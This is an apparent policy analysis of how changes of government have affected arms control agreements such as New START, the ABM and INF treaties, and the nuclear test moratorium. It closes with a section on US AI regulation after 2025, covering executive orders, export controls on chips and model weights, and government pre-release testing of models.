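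In 1996 Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty still has not entered into force. Even so, the United States has gone without a nuclear test through six changes of party in the White House.

Trump has come closest to ending the moratorium. Officials in his first administration discussed a test in 2020. On October 30, 2025, he said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. According to the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, other officials have since accused Russia and China of secret low-yield tests and suggested that the United States might match them.

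American officials say that one of those tests took place in China on June 22, 2020. The international body that monitors nuclear tests recorded two very small seismic events that day but could not determine their cause. If China did not test, the world set a record on January 14, 2026, for the longest time without a nuclear explosion since the first one in 1945, according to *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (Spaulding, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, reported that it set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada on September 30 to improve the detection of foreign nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

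The moratorium has survived partly because the United States would gain little by ending it. The United States carried out 1,054 tests by its own count, far more than Russia or China, and its laboratories now check the weapons with computer models and experiments that do not produce a nuclear explosion. No American official has argued that the country needs tests for technical reasons. If other countries resumed testing too, they would learn more than the United States would.

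Preparation time also protects the moratorium. The government expects to need 24 to 36 months to carry out a test after a president orders one, mostly because of environmental and safety rules. This delay is much longer than the notice period of any of the five agreements that ended. A president who gave the order midway through a four-year term would probably leave office before the test, unless they declared a national emergency to waive those rules.

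### New START and its expiry

New START more closely resembles the treaties that ended. Barack Obama signed it with Russia in April 2010, and the Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its supreme interests clause let either country withdraw with three months' notice, half of what the ABM and INF treaties required.

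Trump criticized the treaty as favoring Russia, but his 2018 nuclear policy review promised to abide by it. His officials opposed a full five-year extension. They sought an agreement covering all types of Russian nuclear weapons and wanted China to join the talks. China declined, and Russia did not agree to the broader limits.

New START was due to expire on February 5, 2021, 16 days after Joe Biden's inauguration. Biden announced on his second day in office that he would extend it for five years. The extension came on February 3, two days before the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The change of government therefore almost certainly preserved the treaty's full limits.

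In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. The United States and Russia had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia now also stopped exchanging data, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits. Biden's State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and took countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), but the United States did not withdraw.

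Russia seems largely to have kept its promise to stay within the numerical limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites State Department reports that found no large-scale activity above them. Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads for parts of 2024. Without inspections or data exchanges, American analysts could not be as certain as before.

New START allowed only one extension, so it was going to end on February 5, 2026, whoever was president. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On the day the treaty expired, he called for a new, better one.

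Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament six days later that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In Abu Dhabi, American and Russian negotiators had also discussed an informal six-month understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not.

Either side could easily break an understanding of this kind without the other noticing. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) point out that such an understanding has no agreed definitions and no verification. To meet the treaty's limits, the US Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. Lewis thinks that the Navy could reopen them fairly easily, and that Russia would struggle to tell how many warheads the submarines carried.

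The promised replacement has made little progress. In July, Woolf (2026) noted in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that there were no negotiations on a new agreement. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping set no date for their promised dialogue on nuclear risks and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

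Trump's return to office may explain why no agreed informal limits replaced New START, but it does not explain why the treaty expired. Democrats in both houses of Congress proposed resolutions urging Trump to negotiate a successor and not to enlarge the deployed arsenal, so a Democratic president would probably have accepted Putin's offer, which would have produced a one-year freeze without inspections. A full replacement was unlikely under either party, because Biden's talks with Russia had ended in 2022 and a new treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate.

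New START went through three changes of party in the White House, SALT II one and the test moratorium six. Adding them to the earlier count raises the total from 14 changes to 24, and the number in which a Republican replaced a Democrat from eight to 14. Five of those 14 led to the end of an agreement, or six if Reagan's decision in 1986 counts. None of the ten changes from a Republican to a Democrat did. The three additions are not a fair sample either, because they were chosen for having lasted. But they show that a Republican victory did not usually end a limit immediately.

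### Exits that followed a threat

Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) without a change of government. The treaty, signed in 1990, limited how many tanks, artillery pieces, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters countries could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. In 1999 its members agreed on a revised version, but NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Putin suspended Russia's participation in December 2007, near the end of his second term. Oliker thinks he most likely wanted to pressure NATO countries into ratifying the revision. They still did not ratify it, and Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, during its full-scale war in Ukraine.

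Putin has led Russia as president or prime minister since 1999. In that time Russia has abandoned START II, left Open Skies, suspended New START and, in 2023, revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty. Some of these decisions were responses to American exits, so they are not independent evidence. Still, keeping the same leader did not make Russia a more reliable party to agreements.

Five of Russia's neighbors have left the 1997 convention that bans antipersonnel landmines. Withdrawal took effect for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on December 27, 2025, for Finland on January 10, 2026, and for Poland on February 20, 2026. Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The five governments argued that they could not go without a weapon that Russia would use against them.

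Changes of government do not explain these exits well. Finland, Poland and Lithuania had each elected a new governing coalition since 2023, but the prime ministers of Estonia and Latvia came from the same parties as their predecessors. Leaving also had wide support among opposition parties. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, and nobody in Lithuania's parliament voted against it. Lithuania had already decided in 2024, under its previous government, to leave a similar ban on cluster munitions.

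The landmine convention has one safeguard that the five agreements in the first table lacked. If a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. The rule keeps a government from leaving just when mines would be most useful, but it also gives a threatened country a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so giving notice would not have released it until the war ended. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for.

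### New governments that accepted limits

Some new governments have added limits instead of removing them. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, halted Soviet nuclear tests that August, and kept the halt in place for about a year and a half, although Reagan refused to join. He also accepted the INF Treaty's complete ban on a class of missiles. Gorbachev belonged to the same party as the leaders whose negotiators had walked out in 1983, so a new leader was enough to change the policy. The weak Soviet economy gave him good reason to cut military spending, but his predecessors had faced much the same problem.

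Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment in secret under military rule. Civilians took over in Argentina in December 1983 and in Brazil in March 1985, and in November 1985 the two presidents agreed to cooperate on nuclear policy. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a possible nuclear test. The next year the two countries created a joint agency through which inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear facilities.

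The return to civilian rule was one of several causes of nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil. Their military governments had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, but the civilian presidents opened sensitive plants to each other, which the generals had not done. Presidents of the left and right in both countries have since kept the joint inspections going.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons under apartheid, its system of white minority rule. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the program to end. The country dismantled the weapons and joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk belonged to the party that had built the weapons. He gave them up partly because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and he wanted to end his country's isolation. Some observers also suspected that he did not want to leave the bombs to a future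 black-led government.

South Africa's commitment survived the change of regime in 1994, when Nelson Mandela won the country's first election open to all races. By then South Africa had no nuclear weapons left, so a later government would have had to restart the whole program, whereas a US president could restore sanctions on Iran by order.

In all these cases, the country's situation was also changing when the new leader took office, so the leader's part in creating these limits is as hard to isolate as a leader's part in ending others. Still, the cases are evidence against any general claim that new governments are bad for arms control, as are Biden's extension of New START and the part Hassan Rouhani's election played in the Iran deal.

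### John Bolton and other returning officials

John Bolton worked on several of the American exits. He was the State Department's senior arms control official when Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty and when the Agreed Framework collapsed. In his 2007 memoir he called the intelligence about North Korean uranium enrichment the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework. He left government at the end of 2006 and returned in April 2018 as Trump's national security adviser. The United States left the Iran deal a month later, and Trump announced the INF withdrawal that October.

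Bolton's influence is clearest in the last two decisions, because Trump had kept both agreements through 2017 on the advice of more cautious officials.

Other exits did not depend on Bolton. Bush made his pledge on the ABM Treaty before Bolton joined his administration, and Donald Rumsfeld was a more powerful opponent of the treaty than Bolton was. Trump gave notice on Open Skies eight months after Bolton left the White House. Pompeo was secretary of state for the Iran, INF and Open Skies exits, which provided some continuity in the last two years of Trump's first term even without Bolton.

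Trump had promised in 2016 to dismantle the Iran deal, and he may have chosen Bolton partly because Bolton would help to do it. Most plausibly, the general intention came from presidents, and officials such as Bolton affected how soon the presidents acted on it and whether they settled for less than withdrawal. Opponents of an agreement can wait out several presidencies and return to office with the same arguments, as Bolton did after more than 11 years.

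### Which differences matter

Neither legal form nor the other side's compliance separates the agreements that ended from those that lasted. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and presidents later left both without another vote. The test moratorium has no treaty behind it and is still in place. Reagan observed SALT II for two years after he first declared the Soviet Union in violation, and Biden stayed in New START after Russia suspended it. Trump, however, left the Iran deal while Iran was carrying it out.

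Agreements fared worse when a president had to keep renewing them. The Iran deal needed regular sanctions waivers, and the Agreed Framework needed money from Congress every year. Both ended under the first Republican president to inherit them. The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, SALT II, New START and the test moratorium continued unless a president decided otherwise, and each survived at least one change from a Democrat to a Republican. But the Iran deal and the Agreed Framework were also the youngest agreements in the first count, lacked Senate approval, and faced a hostile Congress. Two cases are too few to show which of these weaknesses mattered most.

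How much a government had to sacrifice to stay in an agreement also seems to have mattered. The ABM Treaty blocked a missile defense that Congress had voted to deploy, and Reagan dropped SALT II when keeping it would have meant giving up more weapons. The test moratorium requires little sacrifice from the laboratories. The Open Skies Treaty fits this explanation badly, since it restricted no American weapon and cost little compared with the defense budget.

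A rival's ability to respond may explain some of the restraint. Russia was too weak to retaliate much in 2002, but it has more options now. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned senators in February 2026 that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could pull ahead in doing the same. Putin has also promised to respond in kind to a nuclear test. Even a president who dislikes the old limits therefore has a reason to stay near them. Trump still did not formally accept Putin's offer, so fear of retaliation may keep arsenals near the old limits without preserving an agreement.

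The American cases do not show how much of the effect came from having a Republican president and how much from the officials and longstanding complaints that came with him. All the American exits happened under Bush or Trump, and no Democratic president in the sample appointed advisers who were openly hostile to an agreement he had inherited. The closest thing to a test is Trump's change of policy between 2017 and 2018, when the advisers changed but the president and party stayed the same. This suggests that the advisers had an effect of their own, although Trump chose them and Russia was deploying more of its banned missiles at the same time.

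## What studies of many treaties find

All the American exits came under two presidents, which is too few to show whether a change of government usually endangers an agreement. Political scientists have looked for wider patterns in records of hundreds of leaders and thousands of treaties. Most of their data cover military alliances, international organizations or treaties in general, so applying the results to arms control requires some care.

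### Supporting coalitions and alliances

In theory, a change of government matters most when the new leader has a different supporting coalition, meaning the groups whose backing keeps a leader in office. A leader from a different party usually brings a new coalition, while an heir such as Kim Jong Il usually inherits the old one.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They recorded when a leader with a different supporting coalition took power, and whether the state then abandoned an alliance before its scheduled end. Such changes in coalition were associated with early exits in nondemocracies but had no effect on the probability of early exit in democracies.

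In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) extended the test to UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. They again found democracies steadier than non-democracies on alliances, UN votes and sanctions. On trade, both were more likely to change policy under a new coalition. In an interview, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) said the data run from 1919 to 2018 and cover every country with more than 500,000 people. She added that a new coalition's effect on sanctions appears only when they leave out the United States, which rarely changes its sanctions when a new president arrives.

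Part of the explanation is that a leader who needs about half of the voters will share many supporters with a predecessor who also needed half. The ruler of an oligarchy may need only 5 percent of the population, and the next ruler can rely on a different 5 percent. Legislatures, courts and civil servants can also block or slow a democratic leader's change of policy. Mattes gives the example of South Africa, where judges ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country stayed in.

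### Is American arms control an exception?

Leeds told Rice University's *New Rice book* that Brexit and Donald Trump's changes to American policy "may be exceptions" to a century of democratic consistency. Mattes's reasons for that consistency suggest why arms control might be another exception.

American presidents face only weak constraints on leaving a treaty. In Trump's first term Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia, and it voted overwhelmingly in support of NATO, which he did not leave. But he could withdraw the United States from the INF and Open Skies treaties on his own authority. Voters also constrain presidents little, because few follow the subject. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, 52 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a little about the treaty, and 31 percent that they had heard nothing.

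Weak constraints cannot be the whole explanation. The executive also decides how to vote in the UN General Assembly, and those votes attract little public attention, yet democracies are steadier there than autocracies. Who the commitment is made to may matter more. Alliances are commitments to friends, and Republicans and Democrats have disagreed less about defending allies than about trusting Russia or Iran.

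Mattes and Leeds also worry that their findings may not last. If voters are polarized, a new president gains less by moving toward the center and may want to undo a policy simply because the other party made it. American politics was less polarized during most of the period they studied than it is now, so their average for democracies probably understates the risk that a new American president will undo a policy today.

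### Twenty-four American decisions

A study closer to the subject compares 24 US decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. It classifies 15 as support for arms control and nine as holding back, which meant leaving a treaty, refusing to sign it or failing to ratify it. The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that reliably go with an outcome instead of estimating a separate effect for each condition.

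The comparison uses four yes-or-no conditions:

- whether the president was a Republican;
- whether conservative Republicans were strong in the Senate, measured by their number and how conservative they were, with their strength in 1995 as the threshold;
- whether the treaty lacked reciprocity, because it favored a rival, left out a major power, or had a member that both American parties considered in violation;
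- whether the Cold War was over.

| President | Other conditions | American decision | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Strong conservatives in the Senate | Held back | Exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties, refusal to join the cluster munitions ban |
| Democrat | Treaty lacked reciprocity | Held back | SALT II, the landmine convention, the test ban treaty |
| Republican | Weaker conservatives in the Senate, during the Cold War | Supported | SALT I, the INF Treaty |
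| Democrat | Treaty was reciprocal | Supported | New START |

These four combinations account for 21 of the 24 decisions. Neither party was consistently for or against arms control, but only Republican presidents left treaties that were already in force. The combination that explains the American exit from the INF Treaty does not include Russia's violation of it. This fits with Barack Obama's decision to stay in the treaty after his administration had announced the same violation.

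The combinations cannot explain three decisions, including the exit from the ABM Treaty, which is the clearest case of a new government quickly leaving a treaty it disliked. The exit has the same values on all four conditions as START I and the Moscow Treaty, which Republican presidents supported. George W. Bush's own views and the Republican commitment to missile defense probably made the difference, but the four conditions do not measure them.

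The comparison has other limits. It excludes the Iran deal, which never went to the Senate as a treaty, and it counts only active decisions, so it leaves out the many years in which presidents stayed in a treaty. The Senate's role is also hard to interpret because senators do not vote on withdrawal. A strong conservative group there may push a president to leave, or its strength may only show that the whole party, including its presidents, has turned against treaties.

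### Why hawks find ratification easier

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why Democratic presidents have more trouble getting arms treaties through the Senate. They divide politicians into hawks, who will give up more at home to gain an advantage over foreign rivals, and doves, who put domestic spending first. Their model gives each politician a level of satisfaction U:

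U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician values international influence, which is higher for hawks. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else, and the second is the country's share of influence.

If both countries spend 20 percent, a politician with a g of 0.8 is satisfied with that level and would want to cut only if the rival cut too. A politician with a g of 0.45 would prefer to spend 10 percent even if the rival stayed at 20. Such a dove might therefore sign a treaty knowing the other side will cheat.

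This creates a problem of trust, because a president knows more than most senators about whether a rival will comply. A hawk's proposal to cut weapons is evidence that the cuts are safe, but senators cannot infer this when a dove proposes the same cuts. They look instead to colleagues who specialize in defense, who tend to be more hawkish than the rest of the Senate and can ask for concessions in return for an endorsement. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. Presidents usually provide them as military spending that the treaty does not restrict. Jimmy Carter was close to winning approval for SALT II this way before a series of crises with the Soviet Union made the necessary concessions too large. Obama won approval for New START after he raised planned spending on modernizing the nuclear arsenal to $85 billion.

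The Senate's voting record fits the theory. Republican presidents signed nine arms agreements between 1972 and 2002, and each won the support of at least 88 percent of the Republican senators who voted and at least 96 percent of the Democrats. Only 7 percent of Republicans supported the test ban treaty that Bill Clinton signed, and 32 percent supported New START, which Barack Obama signed. The president's party does not explain the whole gap, because the agreements also differed in content. The test ban, for instance, was a permanent commitment that some senators thought would weaken the American arsenal.

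The theory concerns joining treaties, but its logic also applies to leaving them. A hawk who calls a treaty dangerous gives the public little new information, since a hawk might want to leave a safe treaty too. If withdrawal required the Senate's consent, a hawkish president would have to overcome that doubt, as a dove has to when seeking ratification, but presidents can withdraw alone.

Polarization makes the premium larger. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to respond by avoiding treaties and using agreements that need no Senate vote. Obama did this with Iran by making a political commitment, the easiest kind of agreement for his successor to leave.

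Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks have this advantage only where leaders answer to voters. An autocrat has less need to convince the public, so a dovish one can act on a preference for compromise. Goldfien compares Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev with Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. In each pair, an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but the argument may explain why a new Soviet leader and a conservative American president could agree to ban a whole class of missiles.

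### How rivals respond to a new leader

A change of government also affects what the other side does. *Same as the Old Boss?* (Wu, Licht and Wolford, 2021) studies disputes between strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007 and describes a "turnover trap." A rival does not know how willing a new leader is to fight, so it applies pressure to find out. The new leader, afraid of looking weak and having to make large concessions, responds more aggressively than an experienced leader with the same resolve would. The pressure and the response both make war more likely, even though neither side wants one.

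The danger depends on who takes over. In a democracy, it should be greatest when the new leader comes from a different coalition, because rivals know less about what that leader will do and expect him or her to serve a full term. In an autocracy, it should be greatest when an heir takes over the old coalition. Rivals have more reason to test an heir, who is fairly secure and can behave differently from the predecessor, than a ruler who has just seized power and may not last. The data support both expectations, since the probability that a dispute would escalate fell with time in office only for these two kinds of leader.

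*Changes in political administration come with increased danger of international conflict* (2021), a summary from Binghamton University, gives the example of Trump and Kim Jong Un, who exchanged threats on Twitter in 2017. Trump had replaced a president from another party, and Kim was a dictator who had inherited power from his father. Ratner points out in *The Leftovers* that wars remain rare even when new leaders and their rivals posture this way.

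The study measured disputes, not treaties, so it is only indirect evidence about withdrawal. But if a rival tests a new president by bending an agreement, a president who wants to look tough may see leaving as politically safer. None of the American exits clearly began this way. Russia's main violations of the INF and Open Skies treaties, for instance, were years old when Trump took office.

The political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that political volatility can also make arms control agreements more likely, because a government that may soon face a more hostile counterpart has a reason to settle limits and inspections while it can. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018) presents a formal model in which the prospect of losing an election can help negotiations succeed or make them fail, depending partly on how governments' interests differ from their voters' interests. An agreement made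 before an election becomes the starting point for any later renegotiation, so a government that expects to lose has another reason to sign.

Volatility can also hinder agreement, as it did in Iran's talks with the Biden administration. It probably helps most when both sides benefit quickly, or when the agreement would be hard for a new government to undo.

### Leaving and rejoining international organizations

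Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 534 organizations. The number has not risen in recent years. About half of the states that left later returned.

Research on withdrawals from international organizations found that states were more likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when they were losing power relative to those members. A declining state has a reason to press its demands before its position gets worse. Populism and nationalism contributed to some exits but had no systematic link to withdrawal, since many populist and nationalist governments stay in the organizations they criticize.

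States often use withdrawal to bargain, and by some calculations they back down from about 90 percent of their threats to leave. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. He won lower costs for the United States and canceled the withdrawal before it took effect.

The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Reagan and Trump, and rejoined under George W. Bush and Biden. It is due to leave again on December 31, 2026. A change of party explains only some of these decisions, because Bush, a Republican, reversed Reagan's exit. He rejoined after UNESCO had cut its budget and changed how it hired staff, and at a time when he wanted international support for the war in Iraq.

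These figures are too optimistic for arms control. They cover only organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes the ABM and INF treaties. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers 1815 to 2014, finds that a single departure generally does not end an organization, but that the risk grows with the share of members who leave. A country that leaves can therefore usually rejoin. When one country leaves a two-country treaty, half the membership is gone and no treaty remains for it to rejoin.

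The consequences of leaving also differ. A country that leaves UNESCO for five years loses influence over UNESCO's programs, whereas one that leaves a missile treaty for that long may build missiles. Its rival may do the same, and both would then have to destroy those missiles to restore the old limit. No state has rejoined any of the five agreements at the center of the earlier cases, though five cases are too few for a reliable comparison with a return rate of about half.

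### What leaving costs

If leaving treaties seriously harmed states, new governments would have a strong reason to keep agreements they disliked. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt estimated this harm using UN records from 1945 to 2010 on 2,579 treaties with three or more parties. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew unilaterally only 572 times, about one withdrawal for every 130 ratifications.

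Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, so that states reacting to someone else's exit would not distort the result. For each case he compared countries that belonged to the treaty with countries that did not, matching them on their trade with the state that left, their earlier cooperation with it and other characteristics. He then counted the further treaties each group ratified that the departing state had already joined.

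Members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7.9 percent fewer of these treaties over the next seven years than the matched nonmembers. The yearly estimates ranged from 5.3 to 9.8 percent. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that is about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The two groups had followed similar trends before the exit, which makes it less likely that relations were already deteriorating for other reasons.

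Nonmembers did not reduce their cooperation, although they also knew about the withdrawal. Schmidt concludes that leaving damages a state's relations with the countries directly involved more than its general reputation. The effect was larger for major powers and for treaties with many members. It persisted after the departing state changed leaders, so a new president who regrets a predecessor's exit still faces some of the damage.

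The French case partly supports this. After Charles de Gaulle withdrew from an agreement on NATO forces in 1966, other NATO members joined fewer treaties with France than before, but cooperation returned to its earlier level by 1972, after de Gaulle had left office.

Schmidt argues in later work that a state's withdrawal also pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty, but makes reform harder in other areas.

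The estimate provides little direct evidence about arms control. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Schmidt left out treaties between two countries, because records often do not show which one ended the treaty, and his data stop before Trump took office. Counting ratifications also gives a fishing agreement the same weight as a nuclear treaty. Even so, a loss of about 8 percent spread over seven years is unlikely to deter a president who has promised to leave, because much of the loss would fall on a successor, while the president would get the political credit at once.

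### How large the effect is

None of these studies estimates the probability that a change of government will end an arms limit, and the available evidence varies widely. In alliances between democracies and other states, a new supporting coalition in the democracy has no measurable effect. In a group of American arms agreements chosen partly because they ended, five of the 14 changes from a Democratic to a Republican president ended an agreement.

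The true figure for American arms control probably lies between the American sample's figure and the alliance result. The American sample exaggerates the danger because of how its agreements were chosen. The alliance result may understate it, because governments tend to make lasting commitments where they expect their domestic opponents to agree. An alliance that both parties support will easily survive an election, but this is little evidence that an agreement one party has promised to end would survive too.

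The risk that a state will leave a given agreement is low, and most changes of government therefore probably add little to it. The risk is much higher when the incoming party already opposes the agreement and its leader can withdraw alone. The expected damage to relations with other countries is too small and too slow to offset this higher risk.

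## US rules on AI after the change of government in 2025

Rules on AI itself have been through one clear change of government, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden on January 20, 2025. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI that day, and in May his administration abandoned a new rule on exports of chips and AI models. It kept the older controls on chip sales to China. These were national rules rather than treaties, and they were far weaker than a ban, since none stopped an American company from training a model of any size. What happened to them is better evidence of which AI rules a new administration wants to keep than of how long a treaty would last.

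### What Executive Order 14110 required

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a successor can revoke it by signing another. Most of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed agencies to study risks and write guidance on subjects from biological weapons to civil rights. One part also placed duties on companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense.

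Under the order, published as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), companies developing the most capable models had to report to the government:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run it, and how they guarded them;
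- the results of safety tests, including whether the model could help people make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if it could perform 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

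The order did not limit training. A company that reported a run ten times over the threshold could go ahead with it, even if the safety tests went badly.

### Revocation on the first day

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI, which he called "dangerous". Technology groups had also threatened to challenge it, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden issued it. It was one of 78 Biden measures he revoked that day, according to the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the AI order.

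None of the five arms control agreements ended so soon after a new president took office. Even George W. Bush took 11 months to give notice on the ABM Treaty. Trump did not have to observe a notice period or cite extraordinary events. Congress received the White House's formal notice, *House Document 119-28* (2025), on March 17, eight weeks after the revocation.

The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting regulation in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. A finished regulation would have taken more work to repeal, but that probably would not have saved it. Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, was vice president when Biden signed the order and would almost certainly have kept it.

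### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before the handover. The law firm Steptoe describes it as the first attempt to control exports of model weights, combined with a worldwide license requirement for certain advanced chips. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule limited how much AI technology companies could export, with exceptions for low-risk sales to trusted partners.

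On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status." The second objection had some merit, since the lower tier included Poland, a NATO ally. The head of the bureau, which runs export controls, told its officials not to enforce the rule. The bureau also promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that it gave no timeline for either.

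A treaty's notice period delays withdrawal, but the 120 days before the Diffusion Rule's main duties were due to begin made the rule easier to cancel. The new administration could act before any company had to comply, and it needed only to issue an instruction to enforcement staff.

### Chip export controls

Biden's administration began requiring licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Trump's administration kept this licensing system. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on chips being diverted through third parties. It also warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

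The administration has kept controls on chip exports to China but has changed how strict they are. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. By August it was letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share.

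The controls then tightened again. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to use such chips remotely without importing them. Biden's 2023 order had addressed this only by directing the Commerce Department to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

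The November rule also required licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for those sold to qualifying American-owned buyers. Eighteen months after rejecting the Diffusion Rule, the administration was again restricting sales to countries that are not American adversaries, though to far fewer of them. The November rule took effect three days after the department filed it, so there was little time to cancel it before then.

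### The testing center and the return of federal review

Trump's administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, a testing center that Biden's administration had set up in the Commerce Department, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In 2024 the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The technology site Wccftech reported that these agreements were for research, testing and evaluation. In May 2026 the center added similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which cover both capabilities and security, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

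The new name reflected a change of emphasis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks.

Security concerns soon brought the White House back to reviewing models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed the intelligence community, NOTUS reported. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, after shelving an earlier draft that officials and industry feared would hurt innovation, according to the accounting firm EY. The order created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models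 qualify. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly rules out its use to create a mandatory license.

Ten days later the administration used a different power to order Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic responded that to comply, it would have to disable both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30.

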